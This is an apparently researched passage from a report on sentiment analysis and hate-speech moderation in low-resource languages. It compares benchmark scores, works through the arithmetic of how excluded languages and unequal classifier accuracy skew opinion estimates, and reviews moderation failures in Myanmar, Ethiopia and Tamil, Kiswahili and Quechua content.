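| Swahili | 33.3 | 38.6 | 38.1 |
| Yoruba | 27.4 | 46.1 | 36.0 |
| isiZulu | 22.0 | no training data | 39.7 |
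| Emakhuwa | 20.4 | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The scores reflect differences between datasets as well as between languages. Hindi scored higher than English, but annotators made up most of the Hindi sentences to express emotions, and nearly 80% of the test sentences have just one label, so the task was much easier than working out the mood of a real post. Swahili scored half as much as Hausa here, even though it has far more text online than most African languages and did best in *AfroBench*. Something about the Swahili texts or their labels probably made the test harder.

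The most informative comparison is between Emakhuwa and Mozambican Portuguese, because the Emakhuwa texts are checked translations of the Portuguese ones and so have nearly the same content. The best prompted model scored 40 in Portuguese and 20 in Emakhuwa. The best competition systems scored 55 in Portuguese and 33 in Emakhuwa with training data, and 56 and 21 without it. Translation may have changed some of the emotions, but that probably does not explain a gap this large. Most of the gap is presumably due to how little Emakhuwa the models had been trained on.

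Labelled text in the test language made little difference for English and Hindi and none for Igbo, but it added about 10 points for Yoruba and Emakhuwa. Different teams led the two tracks, so comparing the columns gives only a rough measure of the labels' value. The strongest team in the track with labels combined the answers of five LLMs and came first in 20 of 28 languages. Few Emakhuwa speakers could afford to run such a system on every post.

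Muhammad and colleagues also tested older multilingual models by fine-tuning them on related languages, and the results were erratic. On Hindi, XLM-R scored 70 and a similar model, RemBERT, scored 14. On Swedish, XLM-R scored 10 and RemBERT scored 51, slightly better than any of the prompted LLMs. Both models had the same training examples, so a very low score from one model is weak evidence that a language is difficult. On Emakhuwa, however, all five older models scored below 13.

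### Fine-tuned models in Amharic and Hausa

In *SAINT* (2026), Yimam, Belay and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with prompted LLMs on ordinary sentiment labels. They collected between 1,498 and 1,879 posts and comments in each of four languages and used about 60% for training. They scored the models by F1, weighted by how common each label is.

| Language | Best fine-tuned model | Best prompted LLM |
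|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 90.8 | 79.8 |
| Hausa | 93.0 | 66.7 |
| German | 71.3 | 81.0 |
| English | 69.9 | 72.7 |

The best fine-tuned model in Amharic and Hausa was AfroXLMR-Social, which was adapted to African social media. In Hausa, it beat the LLMs tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, by 26 points after training on only about 1,100 Hausa examples. A small model seems a much better choice than any of these LLMs for a team that can label that many posts.

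The true gap may be smaller. One person labelled all the data in each language, although other members of the team checked the work. A fine-tuned model can learn that person's habits, such as how they separate neutral from negative, while an LLM has at most three examples to learn from. The Hausa test also seems to have been unusually easy for any model with training data. BERT-base, which was pretrained on English text, scored 89 after fine-tuning on Hausa. Models may have been able to get most answers right by relying on a few recurring words or one very common label.

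The English scores are doubtful too. Three of the six models fine-tuned on English had the same score, 64.66, probably because they gave every post the same label. The English posts came from a study of anti-vaccination discourse and mostly dealt with that topic, whereas the other sets covered a wider range. The table therefore does not show that sentiment is easier to detect in Hausa than in English.

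Yimam and colleagues also had the annotators mark the words that expressed the sentiment, then calculated which words had most influenced each fine-tuned model's answer. The two sets of words overlapped little, with an F1 of 15 for AfroXLMR-Social in Hausa. Part of the mismatch comes from the method, which scores words one at a time, while people marked whole phrases. Still, a high score for predicting labels is poor evidence that a model bases them on the words a speaker would point to.

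### The newest scores

Nepali is the clearest case of a gap that has nearly closed. In October 2026, Baral and colleagues tested LLMs and fine-tuned models on sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. The LLMs had no labelled examples, while the fine-tuned models had 2,235.

| Model | Macro-F1, three labels | Macro-F1, five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.6 | 83.8 |
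| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.1 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2 | 70.5 |
| NepBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, open | 86.7 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, open | 79.0 | 62.2 |
| mBERT, fine-tuned | 77.1 | 63.0 |

With three labels, the differences between the commercial LLMs and the best fine-tuned models were not statistically significant. With five labels, from strongly negative to strongly positive, Claude was clearly better than every fine-tuned model, largely because the training data had few extreme examples. Someone who wants to analyse Nepali posts can now get good labels from a commercial model and only has to label a test set.

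However, the benchmark contains only clear cases. Two people labelled every sentence, and Baral and colleagues removed the roughly one-third on which the two disagreed about whether the sentiment was positive, neutral or negative. Claude's accuracy on the remaining test sentences was 89%. If Claude agreed with one annotator on half of the removed sentences, its overall accuracy against that person's labels would be about 76%. That would still be good, since the two annotators agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

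Scores for Setswana, a language of about 8 million people in South Africa and Botswana, are much lower. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini and three open multilingual models on Setswana tweets with three sentiment labels. GPT-5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 62.2 when given a few examples. Fine-tuning raised the open models' scores by 29 to 43 points, but they remained below GPT-5's. Newer models may do better.

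The gap between 62 and 90 overstates the difference between the two languages. Abdulmumin and colleagues kept tweets on which only two of three annotators agreed, while the Nepali test has no such doubtful cases. Annotators often disagreed on whether a tweet was negative or neutral, because Setswana political comment tends to be indirect or ironic. Some of the tweets may also be in another language. A language identification program ranked Setswana second for 30% of the tweets, usually behind the closely related Northern Sotho.

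An older result suggests the opposite. Mabokela, Schlippe and Wölfel (2025), in *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges*, tested GPT-4 and four other models on nearly 17,000 South African tweets about public services. GPT-4 mislabelled 7.3% of the Setswana tweets, 7.0% of those in Sepedi (Northern Sotho) and 8.6% of the English ones. A majority vote of the five models reduced the errors to 0.5% overall, about the rate expected if the models' mistakes were unrelated. This is suspicious because different models usually mislabel the same ambiguous posts. The tweets or their labels were probably much easier than those in the other Setswana study, so the models may not do as well in African languages as in English on harder text.

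Progress has also been uneven among low-resource languages. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) describes a Google model that turns text into lists of numbers, which a simple classifier can learn to label. The model scored 85 on the Indonesian collection that Koto and colleagues used and 59 on AfriSenti, a collection of tweets in African languages. Koto and colleagues had found a smaller gap in the same direction. The two collections contain different kinds of text, so language isn't the only possible reason for the gap. Nepali probably benefits from its similarity to Hindi, which uses the same script, and the local languages of Indonesia may benefit from Indonesian in the same way. Setswana and Emakhuwa have no close relative with nearly as much text as Hindi or Indonesian.

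### Whether transfer brings bias with it

A model with good overall accuracy can still give lower sentiment scores to text that mentions certain groups. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether cross-lingual transfer adds to this bias, using pairs of sentences that differ in one detail and should get the same score, such as "The conversation with him was irritating" and "The conversation with her was irritating". They tested for gender bias in English, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, and for bias against racial minorities or immigrants in all of these except Chinese.

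For each language, the researchers trained a single-language model and a multilingual model on the same product reviews in that language, so that any difference in bias would come from the multilingual pretraining. They also trained the multilingual model on English reviews alone, which is ordinary cross-lingual transfer.

The models score sentences from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). If R is the score, and N is the number of pairs, the bias is

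(1 ÷ N) × the sum of [R(sentence about the majority group) − R(sentence about the minority group)].

For gender, men take the place of the majority group. A positive result means the model scores the minority, or women, lower. Earlier research on English systems had found average biases of up to 3% of the scale, or 0.12 points. A bias of that size is equivalent to a one-point drop in 12 of every 100 reviews that mention the group, or a change from very positive to very negative in 3 of every 100.

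Transfer usually increased the bias, and multilingual pretraining was more often responsible than the English reviews. The largest change was in German, where the multilingual model trained on German reviews often gave sentences about minorities the lowest possible score and was far more biased than the German-only model. Training it on English reviews instead reduced the bias, but it was still more biased than the German-only model. In Spanish, the English reviews increased bias against immigrants. In Japanese and English, racial bias hardly changed. Wherever average racial bias appeared, it was against the minority.

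Multilingual models showed more gender bias than single-language models in English, Japanese and Chinese, but less in German and Spanish, where grammatical gender is much more prominent. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a multilingual model mixes languages that mark gender heavily with languages that hardly mark it. In Japanese, the single-language model had almost no gender bias, while the multilingual ones scored sentences about men lower than sentences about women.

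It is less clear whether the models imported prejudices from other cultures. The researchers suggest that minorities in Germany, such as Arabs, may face similar prejudice in other Western languages, while bias against Okinawans is specific to Japan and would be less likely to carry over. This explanation fits the results, but they say a side effect of multilingual training could also be responsible. All five languages studied have plenty of data, and the models predate current LLMs, so the size of the effect in Hausa or Nepali is unknown. Measuring it in those languages would require new sentence pairs written by people who know which groups face prejudice locally.

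Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. It reduced racial bias after cross-lingual transfer and lowered F1 by only about one point on average, but it made gender bias worse in German, Spanish and Chinese.

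## Whose opinions are counted when sentiment is measured

Health agencies, campaign teams and social scientists add up thousands of sentiment labels to estimate how many people trust a vaccine or prefer a candidate. The estimate can be wrong if the labeling program can't process some people's language or makes more mistakes in one language than in another.

### Leaving a language out

Suppose that 40% of a country's people speak language A and 30% of them approve of a policy, while 60% speak language B and 70% of them approve. National approval is

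0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.54,

or 54%. A program that can process only language A gives 30%, so a policy with majority support looks deeply unpopular. Collecting more posts in A doesn't help, because a million of them would still give 30%.

The error equals the missing group's share of the population multiplied by the difference in opinion between the groups, here 0.6 × (0.30 − 0.70) = −0.24. If only 10% of people spoke B, the error would be 4 points. There would be no error if B speakers approved at the same rate as A speakers, but an analyst can't find out whether they do from posts in A alone.

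A program that handles both languages can still give the wrong combined figure if B speakers post less. If they write only a tenth of the posts, the figure is 34%. The analyst can bring it back to 54% by weighting each language by its share of the population, but only if there are some posts in B.

### Misreading one language more than another

Let p be the true share of positive texts, s the rate at which the program recognises positive texts, and t the rate at which it recognises negative ones. The program's positive labels consist of the positive texts it gets right and the negative texts it gets wrong, so the observed share is

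q = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − t).

Two communities in which 80% of texts are positive can then look quite different:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive share (p) | 80% | 80% |
| Recognition rates (s and t) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Positive texts labelled positive | 72% | 52% |
| Negative texts labelled positive | 2% | 7% |
| Observed positive share (q) | 74% | 59% |

The communities agree completely but appear 15 points apart. A rate of 0.65 is realistic, since the Arabic program in the experiments on Levantine posts labelled about 65% of the posts correctly, although it chose among three labels.

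When s and t are equal, mistakes move the result towards 50%. If only 20% of texts were positive, the program would label 26% as positive in A and 41% in B, making B speakers seem less hostile than they are. Unequal rates skew the result in other directions. A program that often mistakes praise for complaint, as happened with the translated Arabic book reviews, might have an s of 0.65 and a t of 0.90. It would then label 54% of texts as positive when the true share was 80%.

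Mistakes also hide change. The formula can take the form

q = (s + t − 1)p + (1 − t),

so any real change in p is multiplied by s + t − 1. If approval falls by 10 points in both communities, the observed figure falls by 8 points in A and only 3 in B. A health agency watching for a loss of confidence would probably notice it later among B speakers.

Solving for p gives the correction

p = (q + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1).

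This is 0.64 ÷ 0.80 for language A and 0.24 ÷ 0.30 for language B. Both equal 0.8, the true share. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction works only if the analyst knows s and t, which requires comparing the program's labels with those of people who read the language. Rates from another language don't work. With A's rates, the estimate for B would be 0.49 ÷ 0.80, or 61%, hardly better than the uncorrected 59%. The labelled texts should also be the same kind as those under study, because a program may detect complaints in film reviews but miss them in tweets about vaccines.

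Correcting a weak program's results takes more labelled data than correcting a good one's. If a team checks B's program on 100 positive texts, it could easily measure s as 0.60 or 0.70 by chance, and the corrected share would then be 96% or 69%. The same five-point errors for A's program would give 85% or 75%. If s + t equals 1, the program is only guessing, and the formula has no solution.

### The argument about silencing

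Äyräväinen and colleagues argue that neglecting low-resource languages "risks silencing less central communities". They do not measure this risk, but their overview shows how much health-related sentiment research depends on English. Of its eight reviews of health-related sentiment studies, four found that English was the most common language, two included only studies of English text, and two did not report languages clearly. Only 7 of the overview's 38 reviews discussed sampling.

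Windsor (2022), in *Bias in Text Analysis for International Relations Research*, argues that political texts are "not missing at random". They are most often missing in places with war, a secretive government or little money for archives, which are often the ones that scholars of conflict most want to understand. The gaps can therefore cause systematic error as well as leaving researchers with less data. Some surviving documents are crooked scans of typewritten pages with notes in the margins, which text-scanning software handles badly. Most programs for analysing the text work only in English.

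Researchers' own languages add to the problem. Windsor surveyed 130 American doctoral programmes in political science, and only 9 of the 60 that replied required a foreign language. She also describes a human rights trial in Guatemala in which interpreters translated the Ixil word *ch'ich'* as "instrument" when it could mean a plane or a helicopter. Lawyers often thought the witnesses were being evasive or could not identify the aircraft.

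Windsor's most striking case is the Arab Spring. Widely used event datasets, which programs compile by extracting records of protests and attacks from news reports, missed the start of the uprisings partly because they relied on English-language news agencies. She says local news might have revealed it. This is plausible, but she doesn't present a test showing that adding Arabic sources produces an earlier warning. Event data also record what people did rather than how they felt, so the case supports the argument about sentiment only by analogy.

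Machine translation may solve part of the problem. In *Automated content analysis across six languages*, Windsor and two colleagues compared human and machine translations of United Nations documents, using a program that counts words in categories such as emotion. The two kinds of translation produced fairly similar counts, though Windsor later noted that the differences were largest for Chinese and Arabic. The documents were formal texts in some of the world's best-supported languages, so the result is little evidence of how well machine translation would work for slang in Hausa.

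A Hausa speaker whose posts no program can process still has Hausa readers, so "silencing" is a strong word for this exclusion. But the speaker does lose influence over anyone who relies on sentiment totals. How much that matters depends on whether the totals are wrong and whether anyone acts on them.

### Vaccine attitudes measured in English

Researchers have often used English posts as evidence about the whole world. *A Comparative Study on Distancing, Mask and Vaccine Adoption Rates* covers attitudes to Covid-19 measures in many countries, but it scored only the English tweets, which were 65% of the total. If the other 35% were 20 points less favourable, the English figure would be 7 points too high for the whole collection. The error could be much larger in a country where few people tweet in English. The researchers acknowledge that they do not adequately represent non-English-speaking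 nations, but say the broad trends were consistent across countries. That is only limited reassurance, because people who tweet in English may resemble one another more than they resemble their neighbours.

*The Evolution and Disparities of Online Attitudes Toward COVID-19 Vaccines* uses only English tweets to describe "the international population on social media". The researchers say that this and other limitations did not affect their overall findings, but they can't establish that from English data alone.

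Sentiment analysis that covers several languages may be more accurate in some than in others. *Measuring Shifts in Attitudes Towards COVID-19 Measures in Belgium Using Multilingual BERT* (2021) analysed tweets in several languages but left differences in accuracy between the languages for future work. Until someone measures them, a gap between Belgium's language communities could be a real disagreement or the kind of error that separates A from B above. *Cross-language sentiment analysis of European Twitter messages during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) assumes that people perceive sentiment similarly across languages, which the researchers say is open to question. *A Comprehensive Analysis of COVID-19 Vaccine Discourse by Vaccine Brand on Twitter in Korea* translated Korean tweets into English before scoring them, because the researchers had no Korean program they considered adequate. They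 found mostly negative sentiment, and warned that the scores may depend heavily on the translation.

Few researchers have collected the data this correction requires. Karafillakis, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Social Media Monitoring Related to Vaccination*, reviewed 86 studies, 60 of which analysed sentiment. Almost none evaluated the accuracy of their methods, yet 15 of the 86 treated online discussion as a guide to public opinion.

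*Spatiotemporal trends in COVID-19 vaccine sentiments on a social media platform* defends "social listening", in which health agencies follow online discussion to adjust their policies. It reasonably argues that trends over time and between places can inform policy even if users don't represent the population. A constant error doesn't affect a trend over time, but an inaccurate program still makes the trend look smaller than it is. Comparisons between places are riskier, because places often differ in language too.

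These studies left people out or measured their sentiment with unknown accuracy, but they don't show that an agency made a worse decision as a result. Karafillakis and colleagues found little evidence that public health bodies were investing in social listening, although their search ended in December 2018, before the pandemic.

### Where other languages gave a different answer

The clearest case of language changing a result concerns opinions about chatbots. Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, collected 6.8 million tweets about generative AI tools in 14 languages, 59% of them in English. They used a different sentiment model for each language and scored tweets from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Because scores from different models are not comparable, they compared each language's tweets about AI with 50,000 random tweets in the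 same language. Here are the results for chat tools such as ChatGPT in seven of the languages:

| Language | Tweets about chat tools | Random tweets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.130 | 0.051 | +0.079 |
| English | 0.175 | 0.116 | +0.059 |
| Turkish | 0.166 | 0.222 | −0.056 |
| Spanish | −0.349 | −0.277 | −0.072 |
| Japanese | 0.064 | 0.263 | −0.199 |
| Indonesian | −0.374 | 0.123 | −0.497 |
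| Italian | −0.599 | −0.047 | −0.552 |

Tweets about chat tools were more positive than usual in English and French but more negative in the other 12 languages. A researcher who looked only at English would have concluded that Twitter users had responded favorably to chatbots. Murayama and colleagues note that earlier research, including a study that found mostly positive tweets about ChatGPT, had relied mainly on English posts.

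The raw scores would have hidden some of this. English and Turkish have almost the same score for chat tools, but one is above its usual level and the other below. Comparing tweets with others in the same language is a good way to avoid this problem. If a model's error rate is the same in both sets of tweets, the errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it. The direction is therefore more reliable than the size, and the table doesn't show that Italians disliked chatbots ten times as much as Turks did. The error rates may also differ between the two sets, since a tweet that quotes a chatbot's answer is unlike an ordinary tweet.

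*Combining Twitter and Mobile Phone Data to Observe Border-Rush* (2024) reports a similar contrast in reactions to Turkey opening its border with the European Union to migrants. Tweets were negative on average in English and Greek and neutral in Turkish. In Arabic, sentiment dropped sharply in the second week and peaked in the fourth. An aid organisation that followed only English tweets would have seen steadily negative sentiment and missed the swings among Arabic speakers, who probably included many of the people trying to cross.

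This evidence is weaker than the chatbot results because the researchers compared scores directly across languages. They found words with extreme sentiment scores in English and Turkish but none in Greek or Arabic. People may have written more mildly in those two languages, or the program may have recognised fewer words in them.

### Nigeria's 2023 election

Election results offer a way to check what tweets seem to show. For *From Twitter to Aso-Rock* (2023), Olabanjo, Wusu and colleagues collected about 2 million tweets before Nigeria's presidential election of February 2023 and used only those in English. Peter Obi of the Labour Party had the most positive sentiment of the three leading candidates. A poster by Oladipupo, which scored tweets with the program TextBlob, also pointed to Obi as the front-runner, although predicting the winner was not its aim. Bola Tinubu won the election, and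 Obi came third with about a quarter of the vote.

The English-only rule may explain the error, but its overall effect on Obi's measured support is unclear without scores for the excluded tweets. According to *NaijaSenti* (2022), most Nigerians speak Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin. Leaving out Hausa probably inflated Obi's measured support, because he did badly in much of the largely Hausa-speaking north. But the rule also excluded tweets in Igbo, the main language of the southeast, where his support was strongest.

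A second collection of tweets suggests that language was not the main problem. *A dataset of the 2023 presidential election in Nigeria* (Odegbile and Oyelami, 2024) describes 367,701 tweets gathered using hashtags for the three candidates. Before cleaning, 48% of the tweets came from searches for Obi's hashtags, almost twice his share of the vote. Removing duplicates and non-English tweets cut the collection by 11%, so at most 11% of the tweets were in other languages. Even if support for Obi was 40 points lower in those tweets, including them would have changed the total by less than 5 points. However, the hashtag searches may have missed many Hausa tweets.

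Obi's supporters were more active online. *EkoHate* (2024), a study of abusive tweets about the election in Lagos, describes the Labour Party as particularly popular on social media and among young people. Traditional polling also failed, although it did not depend on whether a program could read Hausa. Zikoko's *Peter Obi Wants Your Shishi, and Other Campaign Lessons from Last Week* reported that Obi had won three major polls, while the credit-rating agency Fitch expected a Tinubu victory.

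The sentiment models may also have been unsuitable. Olabanjo and colleagues trained theirs on IMDB film reviews. Their best model was 94% accurate, but this figure probably describes its performance on film reviews, not on Nigerian political tweets.

Forecasting failed in a similar way in Turkey, where most voters share a language. *Prediction of the 2023 Turkish Presidential Election Results Using Social Media Data* (2023) reports a forecast that was consistent with the polls, but neither matched the first-round result in May, when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan led Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu by about four points.

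### When missing languages and unrepresentative users combine

In any language, people who post about a subject differ from those who don't. Karafillakis and colleagues found that people who discuss vaccination online tend to be younger and are more often women. They recommend treating such posts as evidence about particular groups rather than the whole population. Studying only English posts narrows the group further. *Measuring Cultural Relativity of Emotional Valence and Arousal* (2013) warns that the people in a region who use Twitter, "and do so in English, may be a biased sample" of its population.

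The two biases can cancel out or add up. In the country with languages A and B, suppose that approval of the policy is 15 points higher among people who post than among all speakers of their language. Approval among those who post is then 45% for A speakers and 85% for B speakers.

| Whose opinions the analyst measures | Approval | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 54% | 0 |
| All A speakers | 30% | −24 points |
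| A speakers who post | 45% | −9 points |
| A and B speakers who post, weighted by population | 69% | +15 points |

Adding the missing language makes the national estimate worse, because the two errors had partly cancelled each other out. If people who post were instead 15 points less favourable, the A-only estimate would be 15%, and adding B would improve it to 39%. An analyst can't tell which situation applies without a survey or some other evidence about people who don't post.

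Adding B is still worthwhile because it reveals a 40-point difference between the language groups that the A-only analysis missed. It also makes further corrections possible. For example, an analyst who knows the ages of the people posting can give young people's posts less weight and older people's more, but only in a language the program can process.

Unequal accuracy also affects the result. If the program recognises 90% of positive and negative texts in A but only 65% in B, the weighted figure drops from 69% to 55%. This is within a point of the true 54%, but only because the program's mistakes happen to offset the enthusiasm of the people who post. A single match between a sentiment score and an election result or poll is therefore weak evidence that the method works, especially in a country with several languages.

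## Moderation of hate speech and incitement in neglected languages

Social media companies use text classifiers much like those that label sentiment to detect hate speech, threats and incitement to violence. Analysts measuring public opinion can sometimes correct their totals for a classifier's mistakes, but each mistake in moderation directly affects someone, who keeps receiving threats or loses a harmless post.

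### How a platform checks a post

Automated tools usually examine a post first. Some search for listed words or compare images with known forbidden ones, while a classifier estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, describes this process for suspected terrorist content on Facebook. Each post gets a score, and specialist reviewers see the highest-scoring posts first. When the confidence level is very high, the system can remove a post or show it to fewer people without waiting for a reviewer. Users can also report posts the classifier missed.

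Suppose a platform removes posts that its classifier scores above 0.95, sends those between 0.60 and 0.95 to reviewers and leaves the rest alone. A death threat in English might score 0.97 and be removed within seconds. In a language the classifier was barely trained on, the same threat might score 0.20 and stay up until someone reports it and a reviewer who understands it takes it down.

The failures add up. Imagine 1,000 threatening posts in each of two languages, with users reporting 30% of those that the classifier misses:

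| | Well-covered language | Neglected language |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier finds and removes | 800 | 100 |
| Users report | 60 | 270 |
| Reviewers recognise and remove | 54 | 108 |
| Total removed | 854 | 208 |
| Left up | 146 | 792 |

Companies often publish a "proactive rate", the share of removed posts that they found before anyone reported them. This rate is 94% for the first language and 48% for the second, neglected language. If speakers of the neglected language gave up reporting posts, its rate would rise to 100%, although 900 threats would still be online.

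Classifiers also flag harmless posts, especially when they have few examples to learn from. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) describes a Google classifier that flagged Italian tweets containing *sfiga* ("bad luck") as hate speech. Only three of its training examples contained those letters, and two of them were hate speech, because *sfigati* is an insult meaning "losers". If a platform requires a higher score before removing a post, it removes fewer harmless posts but leaves more threats online.

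Platforms can also correctly apply their rules and remove lawful posts. Better language technology doesn't prevent these removals, and may make them more common.

### Myanmar

More than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh after the army began a campaign of violence in August 2017. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that people had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, in a country where most users regarded Facebook as the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective, but said that an independent investigation was still needed into how far posts had led to violence.

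Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two reviewers who could read Burmese in early 2015, and that its translation tool had turned a call to kill Rohingya into a sentence about a rainbow. Many phones in Myanmar also used Zawgyi, an encoding for Burmese text that is incompatible with Unicode, the international standard, so the same word could reach a classifier as two different strings of characters.

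In November 2018, Facebook published a human rights assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. It said that it had since hired 99 native speakers of Myanmar's languages as reviewers, and that it had found 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar that summer before anyone reported it, up from 13% in late 2017. Detection had probably improved a great deal, but these percentages do not measure how much hate speech remained.

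Hiring more Burmese-speaking reviewers would not have solved every moderation problem in Myanmar. In August 2018, Facebook banned 20 people and organisations there, including the commander-in-chief of the army. Deciding whether to silence a country's military leadership was harder than reading the commander's posts, which any Burmese reader could have done. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's ranking system had also spread anti-Rohingya posts by favouring content that provoked reactions. Ranking can do this in any language, but the danger is greater in languages where the company detects little of the hate speech, because more hateful posts stay up long enough to spread.

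### Ethiopia

In 2021, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents showing that in 2020 the company had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages. Facebook replied that it had since introduced detection in both and hired more people who knew the country.

Another document showed that 87% of the company's budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North America had about a tenth of its daily users. Facebook said this figure excluded its fact-checking partners, most of whom work elsewhere.

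*Beyond English-Centric AI* (Radiya-Dixit and Bogen, 2024) mentions accusations that poor moderation by Meta, Facebook's parent company, fuelled ethnic cleansing in Ethiopia. Gunmen there killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, in November 2021 after Facebook posts had named him and shown his photograph. His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022, together with a researcher and a Kenyan legal organisation. They blame both Facebook's ranking system and a shortage of moderators. Meta responded that it employs people with local knowledge and was developing its ability to find harmful posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya.

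In April 2025, the High Court in Nairobi ruled that it had jurisdiction to hear the case, but it did not decide whether Facebook contributed to the killing. The son says he reported the posts beforehand. If so, the company could have acted without an Amharic classifier if it had a reviewer who could read the posts and had the time and authority to deal with them.

### The arrest over "good morning"

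Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker in October 2017 over a Facebook photograph of himself beside a bulldozer. He had captioned it "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook automatically translated into Hebrew as "attack them". The police released him after several hours of questioning, and Facebook apologised for the error.

The police acted on the translation themselves, so this was not a moderation decision. A general lack of data does not easily explain the incident either, because Nicholas and Bhatia class Arabic as a high-resource language, although its dialects have much less data than the standard language. According to press reports, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Such an officer could have prevented the arrest even with a poor translation.

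### One model for a hundred languages

Companies hoped that multilingual models would fill the gaps in detection. Meta said in 2021 that its XLM-R model could detect harmful content in all 100 languages it was trained on. Nicholas and Bhatia doubt that such a model can work equally well in every language. They point out that developers often test models on translated text, which can leave out the insults that speakers use. When a model makes a mistake, its developers may struggle to trace the cause across languages.

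Whether a phrase is hateful can depend on local context. "Bangladeshi Muslim" is a neutral description in many places, but in Assamese, a language of northeast India, it can be a coded attack on local Muslims as foreigners. A model that has learned mainly from other languages could easily miss the second meaning.

Nicholas and Bhatia did not test a model on the Assamese example, so it only illustrates a risk. They do cite an experiment in which multilingual models detected hate speech in some languages no better than random guessing. Those models are now old, and the newest LLMs may do much better, given how well they label Nepali sentiment. But a model can recognise praise and complaint in a language and still miss its current slurs.

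*AfriHate* (2025) provides data for testing hate speech classifiers in 15 African languages. Native speakers familiar with the local culture labelled each post as hateful, abusive or neither. Separate data for each language matters because a good average score can hide failure in one of them. Such tests can't show whether a company has anyone to review the posts the classifier flags.

### Studies of four languages

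The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit in Washington, has studied the whole moderation process in four languages. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results. Between March 2024 and April 2025, the researchers interviewed moderators, company staff, activists and people who post for a living, and surveyed frequent social media users through local organisations.

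| Language | Survey respondents | Interviews | Had content removed or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 17 | 58% |
| Quechua | 161 | 15 | 42% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 14 | 41% |
| Kiswahili (Swahili) | 143 | 23 | 22% |

These percentages are not error rates, because people reported their own experiences and some of the removed posts may well have broken the rules. The respondents were also not a random sample. In the Quechua survey, for example, about 85% had a university degree. There was no comparison group of English speakers, so the results don't show whether people who post in English have fewer posts removed.

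Interviews in *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025) found that reviewers sometimes saw Tamil posts only in machine translation and did not know the original language. Even companies that hired Tamil speakers did not always assign them Tamil posts. A policy employee at one American company reported thinking about language coverage mainly in a crisis, such as when someone linked posts to offline violence.

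Reviewers who speak a post's language may not know the variety it is written in. A Tunisian moderator, for example, might have to judge a post in Gulf Arabic. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, found that outsourcing firms in Nairobi hired mostly Kenyans to review posts from across East Africa. The word *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but usually means "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan reviewer could mistake a friendly message for an insult. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, avoids this problem by having moderators review posts from their own country, but it has only about three million users, and such a system would be harder to run at Facebook's scale.

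Time pressure makes these problems worse. Some moderators told the researchers that they had to handle 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, that leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each item, hardly enough time to look up an unfamiliar expression.

### Threats left up and history taken down

A Tamil journalist told Bhatia and Elswah that platforms left up death threats and caste slurs after she reported them, but removed the screenshots she posted of the abuse. About 63% of the Tamil respondents who had reported a post said that reporting had not helped and the post had stayed online.

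Among Kiswahili speakers who had reported something, 46% said the platform had acted. But getting the platform to take action sometimes depended on knowing the right person. One Tanzanian woman repeatedly reported an account that was impersonating a relative, without success. After a month she emailed someone at Meta, and the account disappeared within two hours.

Some American companies' rules did not list caste as a protected characteristic, so even a reviewer who understood a caste insult in Tamil could have no clear rule against it. Researchers and activists have compiled lists of Tamil slurs for companies to use. Meta says its regional teams produce such lists for each market, but Bhatia and Elswah could not establish how much those teams consult outside experts.

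Tamil speakers also described losing old newspaper clippings and posters from Sri Lanka's civil war to moderation. Many of these mentioned the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, a defeated separatist group that several governments and platforms class as terrorist. One academic was surprised that the system could recognise a poster in Tamil. In that case, the system may have processed the language well enough, but the rule, or the way the platform applied it, made too little allowance for historical material.

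Of 83 Tamil-speaking respondents whose content had been removed, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions, and only one chose "They don't understand my language". These answers are suspicions, because the respondents couldn't see how the platform had made its decision. Still, they count against treating every bad removal in Tamil as a language problem.

People in North Africa noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which Arabic speakers use in prayer and to express joy. A language researcher at a social media company guessed, plausibly, that nobody with the relevant knowledge had been present when developers trained the moderation model.

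### Quechua

*Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* (Thakur, 2025) covers three major groups of Quechua varieties in Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador. Some varieties differ greatly from one another, and spelling differs even within a dialect, yet some large companies assume that a few speakers can moderate all the varieties.

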